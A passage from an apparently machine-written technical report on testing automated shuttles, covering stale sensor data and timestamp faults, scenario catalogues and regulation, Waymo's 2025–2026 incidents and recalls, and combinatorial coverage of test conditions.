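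But it matters where the counter and time stamp are added. If the image sensor hangs while the next chip keeps packing the old image into new messages, each message gets a new number, a new time stamp and a correct checksum, and passes every check in the table above. The closure feed can fail the same way if the program that reads the city's database stops but the web server keeps sending its last result. NEN therefore requires that designers who use time stamps justify the delay between creating the information and stamping it, and the delay between checking the stamp and using the information. The camera should stamp the image at exposure, and the closure list should carry the time it was last confirmed.

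If the team cannot change the camera, it can compare successive images. Electronic noise makes two separate photographs differ slightly, even when the street is motionless, so two identical raw images suggest a freeze. This check fails if the software repeats a loop of several images, or if compression smooths the noise away. A second check compares the images with the wheels' movement. If the wheels have turned for two metres and nothing in the picture has moved, the picture is old. This check cannot work while the shuttle is waiting at a crossing, when detecting a pedestrian stepping out matters most.

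### What a tenth of a second costs

In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) examined how often sensor data arrives late in Zoox robotaxis and how this affects detection. In a 30-minute log from a busy scene, chosen to strain the computers, the camera or lidar data was sometimes one frame (100 milliseconds) late. They then tested a detector that combines camera, lidar and radar data, using recordings in which the camera data was always 100 milliseconds late. The table shows recall, the share of objects the detector found.

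| Camera | Late data in training | Pedestrians | Cyclists and motorcyclists | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | No | 37.6% | 54.0% | 74.5% |
| 100 ms late | No | 5.7% | 22.9% | 45.6% |
| Switched off | No | 37.5% | 48.1% | 69.6% |
| 100 ms late | Yes | 34.4% | 51.3% | 73.7% |

Late camera data was far worse for the network than no camera data. This is probably because the researchers had randomly blanked out one of the sensors in 20% of training cases, so the network had learned to cope with a missing camera but had never encountered a late one. Both versions of the network received the time difference between the sensors as an input, but only the version trained with late data could use it.

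Adding just 1.25 late examples for every 100 ordinary ones fixed this and left results with an on-time camera almost unchanged. At a ratio of around 20%, late data made the detector worse whether the camera was late or on time. Fan and colleagues suggest using late data up to a limit, such as 150 milliseconds, and switching the sensor off beyond that. This works for the camera, but switching off the lidar did much more damage.

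Public data sets contain few late measurements. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncBEV*, wanted to study longer delays with nuScenes, but its curators had discarded poorly synchronised scenes. The researchers instead created delays by pairing camera images with older lidar scans. When the lidar was half a second late, one detector's mean average precision (a measure of detection accuracy averaged over object types) fell from 70.3% to 24.8%.

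They also scored static and moving objects separately. (Both scores are below the overall one, presumably because a detector that gets an object's speed wrong puts it in the wrong group.)

| Lidar | Static objects | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 61.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 s late, no correction | 22.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 s late, corrected for the car's own motion | 58.6% | 11.9% |
| 0.5 s late, with AsyncBEV | 59.1% | 32.3% |

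Correcting for the car's own motion almost solves the problem for parked cars but does little for moving ones, as expected from the shuttle arithmetic. AsyncBEV also estimates how fast each patch of the scene is moving, and shifts the late data by that speed multiplied by the known delay.

Training the same detector on late data, without estimating any speeds, raised its score for moving objects to 30.0%, nearly as high. But the same training cut a second detector's overall score on data that arrived on time from 62.0% to 53.6%. Zoox's detector had no such loss. This may be because Wang and colleagues drew delays at random from zero to half a second throughout this training, while Zoox added only a few late examples. The detectors and data also differed, so a team should try several ratios of late to on-time data on its own network.

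Published figures are a poor guide to how much delay a particular detector can tolerate. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that delaying the lidar by one frame cut detection scores by up to 88.5%, a larger relative loss than a half-second delay caused in *AsyncBEV*. A three-frame camera delay cut a tracking score by 73%. These delays were deliberate, but accidental delays of the same length would have the same effect.

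### Late help from the roadside

Delays are longer when vehicles share what they perceive, because the data must cross a wireless network. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) tests a method for handling these delays on real recordings from vehicles and roadside lidars. Each roadside message includes its capture time, so the vehicle can compute how old the data are. The method first corrects the late data for known changes in the sensor's position, then lets a neural network make limited further changes based on earlier messages. The paper compares it with LRCP, an earlier method, using average precision at 70% overlap.

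| Delay of the roadside data | LRCP | New method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| 100 ms | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| 300 ms | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| 500 ms | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| 500 ms, with parts of the data missing | 59.8% | 62.2% |

A half-second delay does much less harm here than in *AsyncBEV*, probably because the vehicle's own lidar data still arrives on time and both methods were built to handle delay. The older method is better at delays up to 300 milliseconds, so an operator has to know the delays on its own network before choosing between them. The last row is a harsh test in which whole blocks of the roadside data disappear. Yazgan and colleagues do not present it as a model of any real radio link.

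Larger messages take longer to send, so their data is older when it arrives. With irregular delays averaging 300 milliseconds, the two methods had almost the same accuracy, but LRCP needed 6.45 megabytes per message and the new method 1.01. Over a 100-megabit-per-second link, an LRCP message takes about 0.52 seconds to send and one from the new method about 0.08. A comparison that gives both methods the same delay therefore favors LRCP.

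The methods from Zoox, Delft and Karlsruhe all depend on correct time stamps. If a frozen camera stamps its old image with the current time, the computed delay is zero and none of the methods will correct anything. The shuttle's team should include a test in which the data are late and the time stamp is wrong, and expect a different part of the system, such as the comparison with the wheels, to detect the fault.

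### Choosing the moment

A half-second delay on an empty street does no harm, so a team that injects faults at random moments will mostly record passes. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues showed this in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) by injecting many kinds of faults into two industrial driving systems. Several weeks of random injection produced no fault that endangered safety. When they used a statistical model of the driving system to pick faults and situations likely to be dangerous, they found 561 faults that endangered safety in under four hours.

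Engineers can target timing faults with much simpler means. The shuttle team can go through recorded drives, calculate how far off each object's position would be at a given data age, and look for moments when that error exceeds the free space around the shuttle. A 0.3-second delay is worth testing when a cyclist passes at 5 m/s with a metre to spare, because the cyclist's position would be off by 1.5 metres, but not when the nearest object is a parked car 30 metres away.

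### Checks in a data pipeline

The closure list passes through several programs before it reaches the shuttle. Inputs to learned systems that approve loans or predict demand also pass through several programs. Engineers usually start with a schema, a description of what each field must contain. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google checks incoming data against a schema and compares training data with live data. In one example, a bug makes a request fail, so one field always contains the error value −1. The model keeps making predictions, but they are somewhat less accurate. Because live data later become training data, the next version of the model is trained on the erroneous values.

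A schema check can catch the −1, since the value is not a permitted one. It cannot catch an hour-old closure list, in which every street name is spelled correctly and every field has the right type. For that, the team needs a freshness check, which compares the data's age with a limit. Whether this works depends on which time it uses:

| What happens | Schema check | Timeout | Age since sending | Age since last confirmation |
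|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server stops sending | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The network delivers an old list repeatedly | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The server sends an old list with a new time stamp | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| A database error empties a newly confirmed list | Only if the schema forbids empty lists | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Many monitoring tools make it easy to check when a file last changed, which is the check in the third column. That check misses the third failure, where a working program keeps rewriting old information. The fourth failure needs another check, such as an alarm when the number of closures drops sharply from one list to the next. This alarm will sometimes be false, for instance on the morning after a festival.

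Live feeds can also be less up to date than the training data, even when nothing breaks. Suppose workers close a street at 9:00 and a clerk enters the closure at 9:25 with the correct start time. When the team later assembles its training data, it finds the street listed as closed at 9:10, but the closure was not yet in the feed when a shuttle drove past at that time. A network trained on this data learns to treat the closure feed as always right, and may give too little weight to cones in the camera images.

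The team can fix this by storing every list exactly as the shuttle received it, with its arrival time, and training on those copies. The city's corrected records are still useful, because comparing them with the stored copies shows how late the feed was each day. After a few months, the team can replace the guessed closure rate in its age limit with a measured one, and it will have some real stale lists to train and test on.

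## What do scenario catalogues for automated vehicles contain, and what do they leave out?

To test a listed condition, engineers have to place it in a traffic situation, because its effect depends on what is happening around the vehicle. Late lidar data, for example, matters when a cyclist is passing but hardly matters on an empty street. Scenario catalogues supply the street, the other road users and the order of events that a test needs. They describe traffic well but contain less about the state of the vehicle's own sensors and about events that affect a whole fleet at once.

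### One cut-in at three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios, which much of the field now uses. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a slower van in the next lane moves into the shuttle's lane just ahead of it". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

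| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle's speed | 3–10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Van's speed | 0–8 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Gap when the van crosses the lane line | 2–30 m | 9 m |
| Van's sideways speed | 0.3–1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |

The team also has to decide which of these cut-ins the shuttle should survive, because no vehicle can avoid all of them. If the van keeps its speed, the shuttle avoids a collision when the gap is at least

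gap needed = v²/(2a) + v × t

where v is the closing speed, a is the shuttle's braking deceleration and t is the delay before the brakes take effect. In the concrete scenario, v is 6 m/s. With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds, the shuttle needs 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 metres. (The UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping used the same two figures to define the cut-ins a car must avoid.) A collision at a gap of 9 metres is therefore the shuttle's failure, while a collision at 4 metres is not.

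### Six layers

PEGASUS, a German research project (2016–2019) on testing motorway automation, sorted the contents of a scenario into six layers. The right-hand column applies them to the cut-in.

| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Geometry and surface | Two straight lanes, wet asphalt |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs, markings, barriers | A dashed line between the lanes |
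| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, diversions | Cones that close the van's lane |
| 4. Objects | Road users and their movements | The van and the shuttle |
| 5. Environment | Weather and light | Low sun ahead |
| 6. Digital information | Maps, radio messages | The closure list |

The version that Zhu uses in her hazard analysis moves signs and markings into the first layer and gives the second to roadside structures.

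The six layers can describe low sun, a flooded road and the closure list, although whoever writes a scenario still has to remember to specify how old the list is. They leave out mud on the lens because they describe the shuttle's surroundings, so an engineer could fill in all six carefully and still test the shuttle only with a clean camera. The obvious fix is to add a seventh layer for the state of the vehicle and its sensors.

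### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records are the oldest source of scenarios. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts US police-reported crashes involving light vehicles into 37 types, according to what the vehicles were doing just before the crash. A typology like this comes with frequencies, so a team can start with the situations that hurt the most people. But it is based on the failures of human drivers, so it largely omits those particular to automated vehicles, such as braking hard after mistaking a road sign for a vehicle, or crashing because of mud on a camera.

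Recorded driving provides measurements that police reports lack, such as speeds and gaps. For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed German motorways from a drone and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles, including 5,600 complete lane changes. This is enough data to set realistic ranges of speeds and gaps for a cut-in. However, the drone flew in daylight and good weather, so the ranges describe lane changes in good visibility.

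In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of simple measures for picking dangerous moments out of a large set of recordings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises documents on UN vehicle rules. The recordings included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.832. This means that if one crash and one normal drive were chosen at random, the crash would score as more dangerous about 83% of the time. Distance to the vehicle ahead did slightly better, at 0.883. Both measures concern nearby vehicles. If a shuttle with an hour-old list of closures turned into a closed street, its time to collision would not indicate danger until it reached the workers.

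Zhu's reconstruction software, which starts from safety-driver takeovers instead, rebuilds each scene from the vehicle's list of detected objects. Because a perception error may have caused the takeover, the software first corrects inaccurate positions, selects the relevant objects, and handles objects that the vehicle falsely detected or missed. The object list doesn't record glare or a dirty lens, so if either caused the takeover, someone has to add it to the reconstruction by hand.

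Experts can also derive scenarios from principles. ISO 34502 (2022), a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways, divides the causes of critical situations into three classes:

- Traffic disturbances come from other road users. Analysts combine the type of road section (main carriageway, merge or exit), what the automated vehicle is doing (keeping or changing lane) and what another vehicle does (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or braking). This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 functional scenarios.
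- Vehicle disturbances act on the vehicle's motion, such as a crosswind or a slippery surface.
- Perception disturbances interfere with what the sensors receive, whether the cause lies in the sensor, in the surroundings or in the object the sensor should detect.

The perception class covers the muddy lens, which PEGASUS does not. A team could also file the stale closure list there if it counts the feed as a sensor. The three classes differ in how completely they can be listed. Geometry limits what other vehicles can do on a motorway, so 24 combinations may be close to a complete list at that level of detail, but there is no comparable limit on what can come between a lens and the street.

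### A hundred million versions of one manoeuvre

The four parameters of the cut-in leave out much of the scene. Adding the van's length, how hard it brakes after changing lane, the width of the lanes and the distance to the vehicle behind makes eight. With ten values each, they give 100 million concrete scenarios. If each scenario takes ten seconds to simulate, running them all takes about 32 years on one computer, or 12 days on a thousand.

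Twelve days is the time needed for one manoeuvre under one set of conditions. Repeating the exercise for the 80 combinations of conditions in the shuttle's ODD would take the thousand computers two and a half years, and all 729 combinations would take 23 years.

Even then, the grid can miss a danger that occurs only within a narrow range. Ten evenly spaced values between 2 and 30 metres are 3.1 metres apart. Suppose the network fails to detect the van over only half a metre of that range, because the van's rear window reflects the sun straight into the camera there. There is about a 16% chance that one of the ten values falls within that half metre.

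Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations of values to test. If they draw values as often as they occur in real traffic, they get ordinary driving and miss rare conditions for the same reason the recordings do. Combinatorial methods pick a much smaller set in which, for example, every pair of values still occurs together. A team can also start with conditions it already suspects will cause problems.

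### Adding a rare condition to an ordinary scenario

Zhu takes the last of these approaches. Her method adds a difficult condition from her catalogue to a reference scenario, then derives test cases from the combination. It checks that the two are compatible, since a cyclist cannot leave the cycle lane on a road that has none, and controls how much the generated cases vary. She tried it in simulation, first with one reference scenario and then with several, and concludes that working from difficult conditions can help significantly in finding and building critical test cases. Simulated cases like these can show that a condition can make a scenario harder for a given system, but not how often that condition and scenario occur together on the road.

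The cut-in example shows why injecting these conditions is useful. In this illustration, a wet road reduces braking from 6 to 4 m/s², and a half-soiled lens delays the network's detection of the van by half a second.

| Road | Lens | Gap needed | Result at 9 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Clean | 5.1 m | Avoids the van |
| Wet | Clean | 6.6 m | Avoids the van |
| Dry | Half soiled | 8.1 m | Avoids the van |
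| Wet | Half soiled | 9.6 m | Hits the van |

If a team injected one condition at a time, the shuttle would pass every run. It collides only when the conditions are combined, and they tend to occur together because lorries throw up mud on wet roads.

This case can occur even though the ODD allows a partly soiled lens only at up to 8 km/h, because the shuttle is still travelling at 36 km/h just after the mud lands. The test should therefore add the mud just before the van moves over. The half-second is a guess until somebody measures it behind a real dirty lens, and the result in the last row depends on it. With a quarter of a second, the shuttle needs only 8.1 metres on the wet road and stops in time.

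### Letting software look for the failure

A search program can replace some of this guesswork. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues first used to look for near mid-air collisions with the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation. It gains a large reward if the system under test fails and pays a penalty for each unlikely disturbance it uses. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the successive disturbances, it looks for the failure with the largest value of

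log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

Adaptive stress testing approximates the most probable way for a system to fail. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied it to driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their program moved simulated pedestrians at a crossing and added noise to the car's sensor readings until the car hit someone.

Suppose the shuttle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dirty lens and a 1 in 100 chance of a close cut-in on a wet road. The combination scores −11.5. A van that stops suddenly for no reason, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, scores −16.1. The search would report the dirty-lens case first, which is the more useful finding.

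However, the program can only use the disturbances that its simulator offers. If the simulator has no control for mud, the search cannot find the muddy lens. The ranking also depends on probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for rare conditions. If the team believes that soiled lenses occur once in a billion drives, the search will rank the stationary van first. Failure search therefore works best after a hazard analysis has identified the controls the simulator needs, and is a poor substitute for that analysis.

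### Generated worlds

Generative networks make simulators less restrictive, because an engineer can ask for a scene that nobody has modelled. Waymo introduced such a system, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive scenes, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include an elephant on the road and a tornado.

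Waymo illustrated the announcement with example scenes but gave no measurements of whether its driving software reacts to a generated scene as it would to the real one. Those measurements matter because a generated flood can look convincing to a person and still reflect laser pulses in a way that no water does. Severity is also harder to control with a text request than with a formula. An operator can set a fog formula to the ODD's limit of 100 metres, but "thick fog in the morning" doesn't specify a distance, so the team has to measure the fog's thickness from the generated images.

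A few real recordings allow the same kind of check on generated scenes as on artificial mud. A company with a few recorded drives through standing water could generate matching scenes and compare what its network detects in each pair. If the detections agree, the company has some reason to trust generated floods for which it has no recording, at least on similar streets and at similar depths. It cannot yet check a generated elephant this way, because it has no real recording for comparison.

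### What European and UN rules require

Regulation is both a source of scenarios and a reason for keeping a catalogue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area, so it would apply to the shuttle in the EU. The Commission has since amended it. The original text defines three kinds of scenario:

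- Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations within the ODD in which interactions with other traffic stay non-critical.
- Critical scenarios involve edge cases or operational insufficiencies that lead to emergency operation. The Commission's examples include heavy rain, "low sunlight glaring cameras" and connectivity problems.
- Failure scenarios involve the failure of a component.

The shuttle's hung server and the low sun both fit the second definition, and a broken washer pump fits the third. The wording describes edge cases as unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability, but the sun is low twice a day. A manufacturer that takes "unexpected" literally could leave out predictable conditions like this one. It is safer to read the examples as part of the definition and include every foreseeable condition that can push the vehicle into emergency operation.

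A manufacturer applying for approval has to describe the ODD and its boundary conditions, how it selected scenarios of each kind, and its acceptance criteria. It also has to explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe during faults and disturbances and when conditions exceed the ODD. The automated vehicle must not increase the overall risk compared with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

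On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two further sets of rules: a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation (GTR) that also suits countries without such approval. Both apply to SAE level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both are based on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The table compares them with the EU regulation.

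| | EU 2022/1426 | UN rules of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Fully automated, in three listed uses | SAE level 3 and above |
| Situations | Nominal, critical, failure | Nominal, critical, failure |
| Standard of comparison | Manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | Competent and careful human driver |
| Main evidence | Technical specifications, tests and the manufacturer's documents | Safety case, supported by simulation, track and road tests |
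| After approval | In-service monitoring and reporting | In-service monitoring and reporting |

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, this was expected to take about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on July 30 gives them six months to object. The draft, numbered 185, fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

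One advantage of the safety-case approach for rare conditions is that manufacturers must explain why their scenarios are enough for their own ODD. If there were a fixed set of official tests instead, everybody would soon train for those tests. However, the authority can examine only the argument it receives. If a manufacturer never thought of a half-soiled lens, its safety case can look complete without it.

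The authority could compare the argument with a shared taxonomy, but the UN working group left one out. In May 2026, the group listed the taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics that the original versions do not address, along with connectivity and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UK pointed out in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment in the regulation. The drafters went further on simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment to the GTR, proposed in June, that would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. A company that tests with generated worlds would have to supply much of the evidence discussed above.

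### Seven thousand dark signals

A blackout in San Francisco gave Waymo a practical test of scenario catalogues. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and switched off traffic lights across it. Dark traffic lights are easy to foresee, and Waymo had planned for them. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

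At some dark traffic signals, a Waymo car sends a request to a person to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. Waymo set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

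Simple arithmetic shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars get an answer quickly. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour it contains 600 requests, and a car that asks then will wait half an hour. (Waymo has not published the real figures.)

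A catalogue built around one automated vehicle cannot contain this failure. In the concrete scenario, the traffic light is out, the car stops, a person answers within 30 seconds and the car passes the test. The car could still pass if the test were run a million times with different junctions and weather. In December, the number of cars in the same situation changed, and none of the six layers includes that number as a parameter.

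The shuttle has the same weakness. Stopping when the closure server hangs is sensible for one shuttle, but if the operator runs thirty, they all lose the feed in the same minute and together could block the town centre. An operator should mark every condition on its list that could affect many vehicles at once, such as a power cut, a storm or a failed server, then test each one with the whole fleet and a realistic number of staff.

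Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they ask for remote support less often, but this makes the cars depend on another data feed, which can be late or wrong. In October 2026, the UK suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for how a vehicle performs when it expects remote support and does not get it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Closed freeway lanes

The PEGASUS scheme has a separate layer for roadworks, so closed lanes are a known condition, yet Waymo's cars kept entering them during 2026. The dates up to July come from two versions of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on June 17 and amended on July 2. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, report the later dates from the second recall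 filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16–29 | The fleet receives new software; freeway driving resumes from June 25 |
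| October 1 – November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall, for 4,488 vehicles, with the final remedy still in development |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

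Waymo responded to incidents three times, and each time more followed. After April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet gets information about closures and responds to them, but in May cars failed by driving between cones. The June software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo issued another update on November 6, and more incidents followed three days later.

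Waymo's stated explanation leaves open whether the fault was in perception, planning or both. In both versions of the first filing, Waymo describes cars that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It left the form's field for the cause blank. A car that does not recognise the zone may need more examples of cones, whereas one that recognises the zone but swerves into it to avoid something else needs a different priority in its planner. Testers would find the second fault only in a scenario that contains both the closure and the other hazard. Wilkins quotes a phrase about the second recall, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", that also covers both perception and planning.

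The filings also don't include what Waymo had tested before April or before it released the June software. Its catalogue may have lacked closures like these, or included them only with tidier cones or without a second hazard nearby. Or the cars may have passed the right scenarios in a simulator that differed from the road in some way that mattered. The published record is consistent with all of these explanations, and each would need a different repair. The counts also don't show whether the June software helped, because Waymo doesn't report how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many closures they passed correctly.

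One incident does suggest that the scenario's wording was too narrow. According to Rivers, the day after the three cars entered the coned-off lanes, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. A rolling roadblock closes a road without cones, signs or a fixed position. The June recall concerned "construction zones", while the November recall concerns the broader "closed freeway lanes". But the wording cannot explain why the three cars entered the lanes on November 9, because those lanes were closed for construction and marked with cones, much as in May.

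To guard against a fix that works only for the incidents that prompted it, a team can turn each incident into a logical scenario and vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the speed and the nearby traffic. It should withhold some of these variants, and preferably some real incidents from another city, from the engineers who write the fix. If the new software handles the Phoenix closures the engineers studied but fails on the Bay Area closures they never saw, the team learns this before the cars return to the freeway.

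Waymo's school bus violations also support the use of held-back tests. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a software fix.

### The officer who went out of view

Waymo's other November recall concerns a sequence of events at an intersection. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's hand signals, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

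An attribute list handles sequences of events badly. It can include "officer directing traffic" and "view partly blocked", and a test with an officer who is half hidden from the start would cover both. But that test would miss a failure to retain the officer's instruction, which can only occur if the car detects the signal before losing sight of the officer. A scenario can express that sequence, with parameters for the time between the signal and the obstruction and for how long the obstruction lasts. A one-second obstruction and a ten-second one could give quite different results.

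The December power cut also made this situation more common. With the signals dark and the streets congested, police officers directed traffic by hand at intersections across San Francisco, and the surrounding vehicles could block a car's view of them. A catalogue that multiplies separate probabilities for dark signals, hand signals and hidden officers would rate the combination as extremely rare, although a single power cut can cause all three on the same afternoon.

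## How can a team measure which listed conditions its data lacks?

Once the shuttle's operator has a list of conditions, it can count how many appear in its recordings. The simplest method counts each value separately, so a wet road on one day and a half-soiled lens on another both count as covered. But in the cut-in example, the shuttle hit the van only when the road was wet and the lens was half soiled at the same time, so the operator also has to count combinations.

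### Values, pairs and larger combinations

A t-way combination fixes the values of t attributes, so "wet road, half-soiled lens" is a 2-way combination, or pair. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the t-way coverage of a data set as

coverage = (t-way combinations that appear in the data) / (t-way combinations that are possible)

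With k attributes of v values each, there are C(k, t) × v^t possible combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of k. The shuttle has six attributes of three values, which gives C(6, 2) × 3² = 15 × 9 = 135 pairs. The measure also works on data collected without it in mind, because any set of tests covers at least some share of the combinations, according to *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

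Suppose the operator's recordings contain every combination of precipitation, airborne particles, light and road surface, but always with a clean lens and an up-to-date closure feed.

| Size of combination | Possible | In the recordings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Pairs | 135 | 79 | 59% |
| Triples | 540 | 228 | 42% |
| All six attributes | 729 | 81 | 11% |

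Of the 79 pairs, 54 combine two of the four well-covered attributes, 24 combine one of those attributes with the clean lens or the fresh feed, and one combines the clean lens with the fresh feed.

If the operator had copied its attributes from an ODD taxonomy that omits lens state and data age, its list would have only four attributes, and the same recordings would score 100% in every row. A coverage score depends on both the list and the data, so a team that reports a score should publish the list with it.

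The operator can also use the longer list to decide what to record next. All 56 missing pairs involve the lens or the feed. Eight more drives can cover them, one for each combination of lens and feed other than "clean and fresh", if the other four attributes vary suitably between drives.

### Twelve tests for 135 pairs

A covering array is a table of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. It can be short because each test covers many combinations. For example, one test of the shuttle fixes six values, so it covers 15 pairs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 12 as the smallest number of tests that can cover every pair when there are six attributes with three values each. Here is one such set of 12 tests for the shuttle.

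| Test | Precipitation | Particles | Light | Road | Lens | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | low sun | dry | partly soiled | fresh |
| 2 | rain | none | day | dry | clean | stale |
| 3 | none | fog | day | wet | clean | fresh |
| 4 | rain | fog | night | wet | partly soiled | absent |
| 5 | snow | fog | low sun | flooded | partly soiled | stale |
| 6 | rain | dust | low sun | wet | blocked | stale |
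| 7 | snow | dust | day | dry | blocked | absent |
| 8 | none | dust | night | flooded | clean | absent |
| 9 | snow | none | night | flooded | blocked | fresh |
| 10 | none | fog | night | dry | blocked | stale |
| 11 | snow | none | low sun | wet | clean | absent |
| 12 | rain | dust | day | flooded | partly soiled | fresh |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their values. Test 4 combines the wet road with the half-soiled lens. If the shuttle fails that test, the cause could also be the rain, the fog, the darkness or the missing feed, so the team has to return one condition at a time to normal until the shuttle passes.

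Tests 2 and 7 combine a dry road with rain or snow. If the team rules these two pairs out as impossible, it should remove them from the total, leaving 133. Each test also covers 14 other pairs, so the team cannot just delete it. It can replace each test with two others, one with a dry road and no precipitation and one with the original precipitation and a wet road. That makes 14 tests in all, though a search program might find a smaller set.

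The team needs to check such rules, because a wrong one excludes conditions that can occur, and the team then won't see that its data lacks them. For example, a rule that excludes rain on a dry road would leave out the first moments of a shower, when the first drops hit the lens. The team should also keep combinations that are possible but outside the ODD, since it still has to test how the shuttle responds to them.

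*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a child crossing the road in front of a car. Ten attributes, such as time of day, fog and street condition, gave 11,520 combinations. One rule, that a wet or icy street always has reflections, reduced these to 9,216. A free program, PICT, covered all 321 remaining pairs of attribute values with 21 tests. The researchers, who work at Bosch, already had eight scenarios that covered 175 of the pairs, and they needed 15 more to cover the rest.

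### How many conditions does a failure take?

Testing pairs makes sense if most failures need only one or two conditions. Good evidence supports this for ordinary software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of software, including spacecraft and medical software, in which many errors came from a single input or from two inputs together. According to NIST, testing combinations of up to six inputs is enough to find all errors in most software packages.

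Nobody appears to have made an equivalent count for learned systems, and the result may not carry over to them. A software fault often sits in a branch of the program that runs only when a few inputs have particular values, whereas small effects can add up in a neural network. In the cut-in example, a wet road and a half-soiled lens together raise the gap the shuttle needs to 9.6 metres, so it avoids the van when the gap is 10 metres. If fog delays detection by another tenth of a second, the shuttle needs 10.2 metres and collides. That failure takes three conditions, and with a slightly larger gap it would take four.

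The evidence on learned systems is indirect. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage led to a better model. That result supports collecting varied data but doesn't show how many conditions must coincide before a network fails. Gladisch and colleagues measured which combinations their data contained but did not test whether the missing ones caused failures.

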